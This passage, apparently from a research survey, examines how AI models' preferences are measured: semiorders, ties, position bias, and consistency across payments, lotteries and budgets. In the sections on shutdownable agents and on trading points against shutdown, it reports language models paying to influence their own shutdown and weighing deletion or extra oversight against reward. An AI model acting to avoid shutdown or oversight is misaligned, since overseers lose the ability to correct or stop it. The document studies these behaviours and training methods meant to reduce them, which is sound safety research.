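The choice between these models matters if a researcher discards the ties and fits a Bradley-Terry scale to the rest. Under Davidson's model, discarding ties does not bias the scale, because the remaining answers follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. In the middle row, for example, the better item wins 4 to 1, the correct ratio for a difference of 1.39. Under the Rao-Kupper model it wins 6 to 1, so the researcher would overestimate the difference as 1.79.

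In both models, the probability of picking x over y depends only on the difference in their utilities and rises with it. Counting x as preferred to y when that probability exceeds a cutoff of one half or more therefore gives a semiorder, as it does for forced choices. A pattern in the true probabilities that semiorders forbid would refute both models.

Both also assume that one tie parameter works for every pair. Ameli and colleagues tested this on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people judge which of two chatbots gave the better answer. With one parameter, the errors in fitting ties exceeded 10%. Letting the parameter vary between pairs, through contributions from both chatbots, reduced the errors by two orders of magnitude. These were human judgments of chatbots, so they say nothing about a chatbot's own preferences, but they show that a fixed threshold can fail badly on real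 data. In the simplest version of a varying threshold, each item x contributes its own amount g(x), and the chooser prefers x to y when

u(x) − g(x) > u(y) + g(y).

Without noise, this is an interval order, where the interval for x runs from u(x) − g(x) to u(x) + g(x).

### Bayesian comparison

A researcher can also compare weak orders, semiorders and interval orders as explanations of the same answers. One way is to assume that the chooser follows one fixed order but makes errors at some rate. For each type of order, the researcher calculates the probability of the answers under every order of that type, then averages the results.

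Averaging counts against hypotheses that allow more orders. If the answers point overwhelmingly to one weak order on five items, they favour the weak order hypothesis over the semiorder hypothesis by a factor of 2,371/541, or about 4.4, because that order is one of 541 weak orders and one of 2,371 semiorders. If they point to a semiorder that isn't a weak order, the support for semiorders over weak orders grows with the number of answers and has no fixed limit. But every semiorder is also one of the 3,451 interval orders, so the support for semiorders over interval orders can't exceed 3,451/2,371, or about 1.5. Five items are therefore too few to provide substantial evidence that the threshold is the same for every item.

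Instead of one record with errors, the chooser may switch between records from one answer to the next. Any mixture of weak orders must satisfy

P(x ∼ y) + P(y ∼ z) − P(x ∼ z) ≤ 1,

because whenever both of the first two ties hold, the third does too. If the model reports no preference 90% of the time for x and y, 90% for y and z, but only 20% for x and z, the sum is 1.6 and no mixture of weak orders fits. A mixture of semiorders might. It has its own constraints, such as

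P(x ≻ y) + P(y ≻ z) ≤ 1 + P(x ≻ w) + P(w ≻ z),

which follows from the axiom that rules out the 3+1 pattern. A book chapter, *Ternary Paired Comparisons Induced by Semi- or Interval Order Preferences* (2011), is devoted to three-way choices of this kind.

Davis-Stober, Brown and Cavagnaro (2015), in *Individual differences in the algebraic structure of preferences*, used Bayesian methods to compare models of people's three-way choices. They reanalysed an existing data set and ran a new experiment that varied the stimuli, display format and time pressure. Weak orders best described most participants, and lexicographic semiorders best described a substantial minority.

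Lexicographic semiorders can contain cycles, which Luce's semiorders cannot, so the study isn't evidence that people have a fixed threshold on a single utility scale. It is still a good example of how to compare orders statistically.

### How position bias can pass the test

Some studies, including Yazan's, record a tie when the model's choice changes with the order of the options. The recorded preferences and ties can form a perfect semiorder even if the model is never indifferent.

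Suppose that coming first adds a constant b to an option's score, and that the model always picks the option with the higher score. When x comes first, the model picks x if

u(x) + b > u(y).

When x comes second, it picks x if

u(x) > u(y) + b.

If b is positive, the second inequality implies the first. The model therefore picks x in both orders exactly when

u(x) − u(y) > b.

This is the definition of a semiorder with threshold b. If the model favours the second option, b is negative and the threshold is its absolute value. With b = 1 and the utilities 0, 0.6, 1.2 and 2.5 used earlier, the model produces the same ties and preferences as a chooser with a true threshold of 1, although it responds to every difference in utility.

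The problem remains when choices vary randomly. If the log-odds of picking x are d + b when x comes first and d − b when it comes second, x wins a majority in both orders exactly when d > b. The researcher would again find a semiorder, with a threshold equal to the position bias b.

The bias may also differ between items. If coming first adds b(y) to y's score, the model picks x in both orders when u(x) > u(y) + b(y). This gives an interval order, with y's interval running from u(y) to u(y) + b(y). A 3+1 pattern could then arise simply because some items gain more than others from coming first.

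Mazeika and colleagues interpret a model that always picks "A" as having learned a way to express indifference. b measures a real threshold if they are right and a bias if they are wrong. The record is a semiorder in both cases, so a semiorder test on flipped pairs can't show whether they are right.

### Measuring bias and indifference separately

An explicit "no preference" option makes it possible to separate the two, but only if the researcher uses both orders. Suppose the model has a true threshold of 0.7 and a position bias of 1 in favour of the first option. Leaving random noise aside, it reports no preference in these ranges:

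| Order | Model reports no preference when u(x) − u(y) is |
|---|---|
| x first | between −1.7 and −0.3 |
| x second | between 0.3 and 1.7 |

Each range is 1.4 wide, twice the threshold. The bias moves the ranges in opposite directions, so their centres are 2 apart, twice the bias. A researcher can therefore estimate both the threshold and the bias from the same answers by adding a position term to the Rao-Kupper model.

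The example also shows why testing each pair in only one order isn't enough. If x and y have equal utility, the difference is 0, which lies outside both ranges, so the model picks whichever item comes first and never answers "no preference". It gives that answer when the second item is better by about 1. Counting "no preference" answers in a single order would therefore identify the wrong pairs as ties.

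A second check is to change the layout by putting the options on separate lines, asking for the item's name instead of a letter, or letting the model reason first. In each layout, half the difference between the log-odds in the two orders estimates the bias. If the threshold shrinks whenever the bias does, it probably came from the bias. If the bias nearly disappears but the model still reports no preference over the same range, a threshold of indifference is more likely. The researcher should also vary the position of the "no preference" option.

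### Improving one item in small steps

Ties that aren't due to position bias may still come from a preferential gap. To distinguish a gap from a threshold, the researcher can improve one of two tied items in small steps until the model prefers it.

Suppose a model has no preference between $200 and a week's holiday. The researcher compares sums of money and finds that the model prefers $220 to $200 and $240 to $220, so each step exceeds the threshold. If the threshold is fixed, the holiday can tie with at most two of these sums, because a tie with all three would be a 3+1 pattern. Since the holiday ties with $200, the model must prefer $240 to the holiday.

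If the model still has no preference at $240, or even at $1,000, no fixed threshold explains its answers. The researcher can report how many such steps the improvement covered, since ten steps without a preference would be much stronger evidence than three.

A long run of ties can also mean that one of the options is vague. The researcher can check by specifying where the holiday is and what it includes, which should narrow the range of tied sums. The researcher can also offer a longer holiday. If the model prefers it to the original but still can't rank either holiday against the sums, the preferences form a 2+2 pattern, which a wide interval can't explain.

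Even this doesn't prove that the model has a gap, since a large enough threshold for that pair would fit too. A gap may also have limits, since a model that can't rank $1,000 against a holiday might still prefer a million dollars to the holiday. But a threshold that applies only between money and holidays, and is many times larger than the one between sums of money, no longer usefully measures how close the items are in utility.

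In a forced choice, the sign of threshold indifference is that the choice probability hardly changes as one item improves. This cannot happen under the Bradley-Terry model if the same improvement has a large effect in other comparisons.

### Agents trained to have gaps

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed deliberately giving AI agents preferential gaps so that they don't resist being shut down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes his theorem that, under conditions that include transitive preferences, an agent acts on its preferences between being shut down and staying on. An agent that thinks it can do more good by staying on will therefore try to prevent shutdown.

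In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley proposes building agents that lack a preference between trajectories of different lengths, and calls this the Incomplete Preferences Proposal. A trajectory is everything the agent does and brings about, and its length depends on when shutdown occurs. Ordinary indifference wouldn't be enough, because if an agent were indifferent between a short trajectory and a long one, a slight improvement to the long one would make the agent prefer it and give the agent a reason to delay shutdown. The proposal instead relies on a preferential gap, which is a lack of preference that can persist when one option is slightly improved.

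In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) trained simple agents to move around gridworlds, which are small maps made of squares. They reduced an agent's reward for repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length. The agents learned to pursue their goals effectively at each trajectory length and to choose randomly between lengths.

A follow-up, *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026), extended the method to larger neural networks and language models. On a test set, agents trained with the method pursued their goals more effectively than agents trained with a conventional reward, by 11% under one standard learning algorithm and 18% under another. A fine-tuned language model came close to the maximum score for choosing randomly between lengths.

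The researchers then put language models in an unfamiliar setting where they could pay to influence when shutdown occurred. In one version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, the mean probability of paying fell from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. Another version covers four language models and instead compares them with models fine-tuned on a conventional reward. The four models' share of answers that influenced shutdown was 5 to 20 percentage points lower, and 17 to 27 points lower in a test where the expected gain from influencing shutdown was small.

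Evidence for a gap, as opposed to indifference, has to come from cases where one length offers more than the other and the agent still chooses randomly. If its choices shift steadily as the advantage grows, the agent is responding to the comparison that training was meant to remove. Choosing randomly between lengths and refusing to pay to swap them are not enough to show a gap, because an indifferent agent could also choose randomly and has no reason to pay to swap outcomes it likes equally.

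These models would be a good check on the small-improvement test. If the test can't detect a gap in a model trained to have one, its failure to find gaps in ordinary models is only weak evidence that they have none.

### What existing data on models can show

The closest thing to a semiorder test of language models concerns lexicographic semiorders. In *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026) gave 20 open-weight models forced choices between gambles, using the five sets and six formats from their earlier Llama study. They averaged the choice probabilities from both orders of each pair of gambles and classified 300 triads for each model.

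In 222 of the 6,000 triads, the choices formed the kind of cycle Tversky predicted, in which models chose the larger prize when the chances were close and the better chance when they were further apart. In 108, the choices formed the opposite cycle. Fourteen models produced more of the predicted cycles, five produced more of the opposite ones, and one produced neither.

Song and colleagues see a resemblance to human choices, but the evidence is modest. If the 19 models with cycles were independent and equally likely to lean either way, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 5 would occur about 6% of the time. But many of the models belong to the same families, so they are not independent. Qwen 3 30B alone produced 54 of the 222 predicted cycles.

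The cycles also don't rule out an ordinary semiorder at a higher cutoff. A cycle of three 51% majorities becomes three ties if the researcher requires a 75% majority to count a preference.

Another result in the paper looks like direct evidence against semiorders. Song and colleagues define "medium-certain transitivity" to mean that if P(x,y) and P(y,z) are at least 0.75, then so is P(x,z). Any semiorder with a cutoff of 0.75 satisfies this condition. In the experiment that varied the temperature, only two of the 20 models ever satisfied it after averaging over both orders, one in at most 8 of the 30 combinations of gamble set and format and the other in at most 9.

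However, the condition as written can't fail when no choice probability reaches 0.75. Raising the temperature pushes probabilities toward 0.5, so it should eventually make every model pass, but the two models passed less often. The calculation therefore probably required a 75% winner in every pair, like the 90% cutoff that Wasson and colleagues used. In that case, the low pass rate means that the models were rarely decisive, which a semiorder allows.

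Song and colleagues have released their code, so a researcher could regenerate the probabilities, apply several cutoffs and test the resulting records for patterns that a semiorder forbids. Each cutoff would produce 600 records of five gambles. The results would apply only to these gambles, and the threshold would depend on the cutoff because the models couldn't report indifference. Chawla and colleagues' models couldn't report indifference either. Their win counts also combine the two orders in which each pair was presented, so the counts alone can't show how much position affected each pair.

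The public data from Mahajan and colleagues are more promising because their models could answer "equal" or "depends". The sixteen values form 120 pairs and 1,820 sets of four, which is enough for a demanding test. The researcher should keep the neutral answers and run the semiorder test twice, first counting only "equal" as a tie and then counting both "equal" and "depends". The test is useful for models that gave a substantial number of both preferences and ties.

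Individual answers would still be somewhat uncertain. The models answered deterministically, so repeating a prompt wouldn't show how close they came to a different answer, and GPT-4o mini could have made mistakes when sorting the replies into categories. A forbidden pattern would be more convincing if it appeared under all five question templates than if it appeared under only one.

Even a clear pass would not establish what causes the ties, because the list contains no slightly stronger or weaker versions of the values. The data could show that a fixed threshold fits a model's neutral answers, but not whether the model would have preferred one of the values if it had been slightly improved.

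## Checking the fitted utilities against payments, lotteries and behaviour

Every test so far has relied on asking the model which of two items it prefers. A model can pass all of them and still rank the same items differently when a researcher asks in another way. People do this too. In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that many people choose a bet with a high chance of a small prize over one with a low chance of a large prize, yet put a higher price on the second bet. Their choices and their prices can each form a consistent ranking, even though the two rankings disagree.

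If a utility describes how a model values an item, and not just how it answers one kind of question, the utility should also predict what the model would pay for the item, which gambles it would take, and how it acts when the item is at stake.

### Payments

*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one utility function fits two kinds of answers about money. Six models read a short description of a customer, such as someone who mainly wants a low fare, and answered on that customer's behalf. In one task, they gave the most the customer would pay for a flight, an apartment or a hotel room. In the other, they saw two offers with prices and said how much the second price would have to change to make the customer indifferent between the two.

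The test assumes that the utility of an offer is the utility of the item minus its price. Suppose a model estimates that a customer would pay at most $200 for hotel A and $300 for hotel B. If A costs $150 and B costs $220, the customer gains $50 from A and $80 from B, so B's price could rise by $30 before the customer was indifferent. If the model answers $10 when asked directly how much B's price could rise, the two figures differ by $20. If it answers −$10, meaning B's price would have to fall by $10, the two figures also rank the offers differently.

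Ford and colleagues asked each model 300 questions, 15 times each. They then fitted a separate utility for each item to all the answers and measured the remaining error, which the table gives as a share of the typical price. The last two columns show how many of 48 comparisons like the hotel example had the two methods differing significantly, and how many had them clearly favouring opposite offers.

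| Model | Error, flights | Error, apartments | Error, hotels | Significant differences | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 41 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 37 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 40 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 31 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 42 | 5 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 20 | 1 |

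The researchers ran nine tests per model, one for each combination of product and customer description. Five models failed all nine, and Qwen failed four. The reversal rate was much lower, between 2% and 12.5%, so the models' answers agreed more on which offer was better than on how much better it was. The true rate could be higher, because a reversal counted only when both methods gave a statistically clear preference.

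The design partly explains the large errors for hotels. There were only three hotel rooms, so each fit had three utilities to account for 23 average answers. For flights, each fit had 19 utilities for 38 answers, so it could match conflicting answers more closely. Hotel prices also ran from $100 to $1,000 a night, and the test counts an extra dollar as equally important at every price. A consistent traveller who minds the tenth hundred dollars more than the first would therefore fail too. The results rule out a utility function of this form, but not all others.

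In a smaller experiment, Ford and colleagues took only four changes, each in one feature such as a flight's duration, and divided them into smaller and smaller steps. The payments for the steps should add up to the payment for the whole change. With two steps, the average disagreement was between 0.5% and 8.3% of the price, depending on the model. With 16 steps, it was between 10.5% and 36.2%. A threshold of indifference could cause this, because a model that answers $0 for every small step will have a total of $0. Rounding each small payment up to $5 could also cause it. The paper reports the size of the disagreement but not whether the total was too high or too low, which would help separate these explanations.

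The study did not compare the models with people. People's stated willingness to pay also depends on how the question is asked, so it's unclear whether the models are less consistent than the customers they answer on behalf of.

### Portfolios and token probabilities

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* tests consistency more directly, using the probabilities of the model's first token where available. Twelve models chose between investments without reasoning first. Each investment had an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures how widely the return varies.

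Besides the completeness index described earlier, the paper defines five others. All of them run from 0 to 1.

- Monotonicity is the share of pairs in which the model favours an investment with a higher return and lower risk.
- Transitivity is the share of chains in which the model favours a over b and b over c, and also favours a over c.
- Continuity checks a series of investments running from one worse than b to one better than b, and asks whether the model's preference changes sides along the way.
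- Reflexivity measures how evenly the model splits its choices between two identical investments.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives measures how little the odds between two investments change when the researcher adds a third that is worse than both.

All 12 models scored 1 on monotonicity and continuity. The other scores varied.

| Model | Transitivity | Reflexivity | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
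| Qwen 3 14B | 0.983 | 0.001 | 0.322 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.957 | 0.014 | 0.644 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.994 | 0.088 | 0.824 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.986 | 0.797 | 0.327 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.000 | 0.269 | 0.763 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
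| GPT-4o mini | 1.000 | 0.008 | 0.586 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.987 | 0.000 | 0.802 |

The paper's text gives 0.957 as the lowest transitivity score, but its table shows 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku. The score is the share of cases in which a model that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, so coin flips would score 0.5. The researchers averaged the log-odds from both orders of presenting each pair before calculating the score.

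The transitivity index counts any probability above one half as a preference. Two investments tie only if their probabilities are exactly equal, which almost never happens, so the index can't detect intransitive ties. A perfect score is compatible with a weak order, and also with a semiorder if the researcher requires a larger majority to count a preference. Indifference matters only for the reflexivity index, which uses identical investments, and for the continuity index, which tests for a point where the preference reverses. Continuity is easy to satisfy because the index includes only series whose two ends the model ranks on opposite sides of b.

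The reflexivity and independence scores are harder to compare between models than they look. Both use the formula

2 / (1 + e^|d|),

where d is a difference in log-odds that should be zero. Gemma 4's independence score of 0.122 corresponds to a d of about 2.7, which means that the third investment changes the odds between the other two by a factor of 15. Llama 3.1 8B's score of 0.920 corresponds to a factor of only 1.17. But Gemma 4 is also far more decisive. One extra percentage point of expected return changes its log-odds by 1.482, compared with 0.039 for Llama. Dividing by these figures, the third investment has the same effect as about 1.8 percentage points of return for Gemma 4 and about 4.1 for Llama. The conversion is rough because the published scores are averages, but it reverses the comparison. Measured against its own preferences, Llama is the less stable of the two.

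The researchers then fitted a utility function with a single parameter for risk aversion, β:

u = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in percent. Every model was risk averse, but to very different degrees. Take an investment with an expected return of 8% and a standard deviation of 20%. To accept a standard deviation of 30% instead, Qwen 3 8B would need about 1.6 percentage points more return, and Ministral 3 8B about 7.8. The formula explained at least 89% of the variation in the open-weight models' log-odds.

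So a simple utility function describes these choices well, at least for investments in this format. The function is also easy to change. After fine-tuning towards two chosen values of β, Llama 3.1 8B made choices that closely matched the targets.

### Lotteries

Lotteries measure the spacing of utilities without relying on how often a model changes its answer. Suppose a Bradley-Terry fit gives a bicycle a utility of 2, a parrot 1.2 and an umbrella 0, so the parrot is 60% of the way from the umbrella to the bicycle. The researcher offers the model either the parrot for certain or a lottery that yields the bicycle with probability p and the umbrella otherwise. If the fitted numbers also work as expected utilities, the model should be indifferent when p is 60%. If it is indifferent at 85%, the ranking may still be right, but the spacing doesn't predict the model's risky choices.

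An expected utility function exists if preferences over lotteries are complete and transitive and satisfy two more axioms, continuity and independence. Continuity requires that if L is better than M and M is better than N, some mixture of L and N is as good as M. Independence requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, never changes which one is preferred. Many people break independence by preferring a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second choice is the same as the first with both chances divided by four.

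*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested several families of models on all four axioms. The models could answer "A", "B" or "Indifferent". In the continuity test, they chose between a certain $20 and a lottery paying $30 or $10. The chance of $30 rose from 0 to 100% in steps of five percentage points, and a model passed if it switched to the lottery once and never switched back. Models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that didn't. Tak and colleagues conclude that models without reasoning often fail even basic requirements of rationality.

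That seems to contradict the near-perfect transitivity in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, where none of the models reasoned. Different scoring explains at least part of the discrepancy. Tak and colleagues count a pair as a failure of completeness if the answer changes with the order of the options, while the investment study averages the two orders first. A model with a strong position bias can therefore fail in one study and pass in the other.

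The benefit of reasoning may also be weak evidence about the models' preferences. In the tests of continuity and independence, the prompt included an instruction to maximise monetary gain, so the questions had right answers and reasoning could help a model work them out. The published example for independence is especially easy. Both options pay $10 with a 33% chance, and otherwise one pays $30 and the other $20. Anyone who prefers more money to less will choose correctly, so this example doesn't test the situations where people break the axiom.

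The models' written reasoning also raises doubts about the neutral answers. When Qwen3 4B had to choose between $20 and $30, it considered answering "Indifferent" because it couldn't receive money, and then chose the $30. If it had answered "Indifferent", a researcher would have recorded a tie unrelated to the value of the two sums.

With reasoning on and no instruction to maximise money, Qwen3 4B still chose almost exactly by expected value, so it was close to risk neutral. The larger Qwen3 models in the investment study were risk averse without reasoning. The tasks and model sizes also differ, so reasoning may not be the only cause, but a risk attitude measured under one set-up may not hold under another.

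A model could pass these tests and still have bad preferences. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) notes that a model that satisfies every axiom behaves as if it had a utility function, but that this function could be terrible.

### Budgets

Economists often test people's consistency by giving them a budget and changing the prices. Suppose a model has $12 to spend. When apples cost $2 and oranges $1, it buys five apples and two oranges. When apples cost $1 and oranges $2, it buys two apples and five oranges. In each case, the other bundle would have cost only $9, so the model could have bought it instead. The first purchase therefore suggests that the model prefers the bundle with more apples, and the second suggests that it prefers the one with more oranges.

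The efficiency score measures how serious such contradictions are. The researcher counts x as preferred to y only if y would have cost less than a fraction e of the budget. The score is the largest e at which no contradictions remain, so a perfectly consistent buyer scores 1. Here the score is 9/12, or 0.75.

In a 2020 paper, the economist Paweł Dziewulski interprets this score as a just-noticeable difference, which connects it to semiorders. To see why, suppose a chooser has a utility threshold of 1 and notices an improvement whenever every quantity in a bundle grows by more than a third. If the chooser buys x when y would have cost less than three quarters of the budget, it could also have afforded a bundle z with more than a third more of everything in y. This gives two inequalities:

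- u(z) > u(y) + 1, because the improvement from y to z is noticeable.
- u(x) ≥ u(z) − 1, because otherwise z would be noticeably better than x and the chooser would have bought it.

Together they imply u(x) > u(y). Utilities can't increase all the way around a cycle, so these choices contain no contradictions at e = 0.75, and the score is at least 0.75. By the same argument, a chooser who notices any increase above 5% scores at least 1/1.05, or about 0.95.

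Careless mistakes also lower the score, so a low score alone can't show that a threshold caused the contradictions. A high score means little if the budgets rarely overlap, because even random purchases will then seldom contradict one another.

Chen and colleagues ran tests of this kind on a GPT model in 2023. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) lists their study among those that found both substantial economic consistency and context effects. The model is now several generations old, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

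### Trading points against shutdown

Questions about payments and lotteries still concern hypothetical goods. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) gave models a simple game with described consequences for the model itself. The model picked 1, 2 or 3, scored that many points, and was told to maximise its score. In five versions, the prompt said that picking 3 would also bring a penalty, such as reduced computing power, more human oversight, shutdown or deletion, with an intensity from 0 to 10. In a sixth, it said that picking 2 would earn the model free time.

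A model that weighs the penalty against the points should pick 3 when the penalty is mild and stop at some higher intensity. The researchers asked each question 50 times at every intensity. With eight models and six versions of the game, they had 48 combinations:

| Pattern | Combinations |
|---|---|
| Large, gradual change with intensity | 1 |
| Clear but more abrupt or smaller change | 4 |
| Significant but weak or irregular change | 17 |
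| No trade-off | 26 |

Mikaelson and colleagues count only the first five combinations as coherent and conclude that current models lack unified preferences. Their classification is too strict to support this conclusion. A model that takes three points at every intensity falls under "no trade-off", but it is following the prompt's instructions, and its choices fit a utility function in which the points always outweigh the penalty.

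Sampling noise can also make a coherent pattern look irregular. The study counted a pattern as coherent only if the share of 3s moved in one direction across all 11 intensities, without any reversal. GPT-4o picked 3 less often as restrictions on its capabilities became more severe, and this share varied by 90 percentage points, but the study classed the pattern as weak because it was irregular. Even if GPT-4o had followed the fitted curve exactly, 50 answers per intensity would produce at least one reversal more than half the time. A better measure of coherence would test whether the reversals are larger than expected by chance.

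Two of the clearest responses were to the risk of deletion. Claude Opus 4.1 stopped picking 3 as soon as there was any such risk, but its answers didn't change with the severity of shutdown. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the risk up to an intensity of 4 and refused it from 5 upwards. A single threshold describes each response, but a utility for deletion fitted to a model's answers would not predict that model's reaction to shutdown.

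### Whether preferred outcomes draw better work

Zhou and Ackerman used the scales they had fitted for seven models to test whether the models would work harder for outcomes they had ranked high. They told each model that if its text won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, taken from either the top or the bottom third of that model's own ranking. The tasks were essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports, and translations from Chinese.

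Three AI judges compared each pair of texts in both orders, without seeing the promised outcomes. Texts written for high-ranked outcomes had a win rate of 51.2% across 8,400 pairs (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a significant advantage. The win rate was no higher when the gap in utility was larger, or when the models could reason before writing an essay.

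The same judges did detect other changes in quality:

| Change to the prompt | Share of wins |
|---|---|
| Adding an appeal to make a strong effort | 76.8% |
| Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Promising to fund something harmful instead of naming no outcome | 40.5% |

One reply is that a utility function over outcomes need not motivate effort. It describes which outcome a model picks when it can have either, but doesn't predict how well the model will write. Even a model that fully wanted the outcomes might write equally well for high-ranked and low-ranked prizes. The benefit of extra effort is the increase in the chance of winning multiplied by the value of the prize, so if effort has no downside for the model, any prize worth having justifies maximum effort.

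But the models could have written better, since a direct appeal improved their work. Zhou and Ackerman also compared texts written for high-ranked outcomes with texts written from the ordinary prompt, without the appeal. The texts for high-ranked outcomes won only 48.6% of the time. A model that wanted the outcome, believed the promise and saw that better writing would help should have written better than it did with the ordinary prompt. The experiment can't show which of these conditions failed. The models did respond to harmful outcomes, so they don't ignore the promises altogether, but training to avoid helping with harm could explain that response even if the models don't rank outcomes.

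Zhou and Ackerman suggest that apparently misaligned preferences are not necessarily a safety concern. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that a model's rankings don't affect how well it writes. A model could still follow its rankings when its job is to choose between outcomes or advise someone who is choosing. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues that fits this distinction. It found that models' preferences predicted what advice they gave on donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

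Measured preferences carry over less well to choices in games, even when no extra effort is involved. Abels and colleagues gave models 24 personas, such as one that cares about the environment, and estimated their preferences from 15 standard questionnaires and economic tests. These estimates did not consistently predict how the models played three games in which their own gain conflicted with the good of the group or the environment. Fitting a model of behaviour to one game worked better, as it helped predict choices in the other two.

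That success may not come from preferences alone. The fitted model also includes habits such as repeating the previous move, planning only one step ahead and making occasional random choices. If a language model keeps the same habits across games, those habits could improve the predictions even when its preferences change. A researcher could check this by carrying over only the preferences to a new game and re-estimating the habits.

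## Finding the cause of a failure and deciding what to report

A model's choices can fail to fit a utility function because of its preferences or because of how the researcher collected the answers. The researcher should check the data first, because faults in it can look like findings about the model. Too few answers can produce cycles, position bias can produce a threshold, and pooling answers to several wordings of a question can make the model appear to have several rankings. The table lists the possible causes in the order to rule them out.

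| Possible cause | Sign that identifies it | What the researcher can still report |
|---|---|---|
| Too few repeats | The violation disappears in fresh answers | A fitted scale with margins of error |
| Position or label bias | The winner changes with the order or the labels | Preferences that hold in both orders and with several labels |
| Pooled wordings | Each wording gives a ranking, but the pooled answers don't | One ranking for each wording |
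| A threshold | Ties aren't transitive, but no 2+2 or 3+1 pattern appears | A semiorder with its threshold |
| Several rankings | Complete rankings from separate replies fall into a few groups | Each ranking and its weight |
| Comparison on several attributes | Large majorities form cycles that run in a predictable direction | The rule, or a separate scale for each attribute |

### Noise, position and wording

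To check whether a violation is noise, the researcher asks the model about the same pairs again and tests only the new answers. The old answers are a biased sample, because the researcher picked those pairs for looking intransitive. Suppose three pairs form a cycle, and each gets 200 new answers. If the model follows each step of the cycle 60% of the time, the same cycle will reappear in more than 99% of checks. If all three pairs are even splits, it will reappear in about one check in ten.

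The next check is whether the violation depends on the order in which the options are presented. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo compared three chatbots' answers to the same instruction. An instruction counted as consistent if the judge favoured the same answer in both orders for all three pairs. Cycles were much more common on inconsistent instructions. GPT-3.5-Turbo was inconsistent on more than 96% of instructions. Its cycle rate was between 21% and 23% however far apart the chatbots were in quality, close to the 25% that coin flips would produce. GPT-4-Turbo produced cycles on 4% of instructions when the chatbots were far apart and 8.5% when all three were similar. Some of its cycles occurred on consistent instructions, so position bias can't explain them all.

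Some apparent remedies made the judgments less transitive. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but increased the number of violations, and letting it declare a tie increased both. Some of the extra violations may have been intransitive ties, which a threshold would permit. Both judges date from 2023, so newer models may respond differently.

Labels need the same check as positions. If the researcher always labels one item Q and the other B, a model's preference for the letter B will look like a preference for the item labeled B, even after the items swap places. Repeating the comparison with new letters exposes the bias.

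The researcher should then test each wording separately. If every wording gives a ranking, pooling caused the violation, and the researcher can report one ranking per wording. The preferences that all these rankings share can't contain a cycle, because if x beats y and y beats z in every ranking, x also beats z in every ranking.

### Close items and noisy items

If the violation remains after these checks, it may come from a threshold. If so, the ties will be intransitive, but no set of four items will contain a forbidden pattern. Position bias can produce a threshold by itself, so the researcher should attribute the threshold to the model only if it also appears in both presentation orders when the prompt offers "no preference".

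Some items may also be noisier than others. The majority choices then still form a ranking, but strong stochastic transitivity fails, mostly in triads that contain the noisy items. The researcher can report the ranking with an estimate of each item's noise. Unequal noise can produce choices very similar to those produced by several rankings, which is the next explanation.

### Several rankings in one model

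Chawla and colleagues argue that the inconsistencies they found in seven open-weight models come from several rankings, each of them consistent.

Their test measures how far the choices fall short of strong stochastic transitivity. They order the three items in each triad by average win rate and compare P(x,z) with the larger of P(x,y) and P(y,z). If P(x,z) is 65% and the other two are 80% and 70%, the shortfall is 15 percentage points. They average this over all triads, counting a triad without a violation as zero.

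Sampling noise alone causes some shortfall. To estimate how much, the researchers fitted a curve that predicts each choice probability from the difference between the two items' average win rates. They then simulated 1,000 sets of answers from this curve and compared the simulated shortfalls with the observed one.

The table gives the effective number of rankings in each fitted mixture, which is 1 if one ranking has all the weight and 2 if two rankings share it equally. The fit allowed at most five rankings. The figure in brackets is the median excess shortfall, in percentage points, across the eight combinations of wording and order.

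| Model | Runaway car | Half-lives | Jokes | Cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 (7.8) | 4.08 (2.1) | 1.64* (2.4) | 2.99 (1.7) |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 (2.6) | 1.99 (1.9) | 2.00 (1.2) | 2.18 (1.7) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 (8.6) | 1.00 (4.1) | 1.00 (2.8) | 1.00 (2.4) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 (3.3) | 1.00 (3.1) | 3.12 (1.1) | 1.00 (1.1) |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 (9.2) | 1.00 (7.7) | 3.49* (5.8) | 4.86 (6.3) |
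| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* (3.9) | 4.48 (5.5) | 1.88 (3.8) | 3.03 (3.0) |
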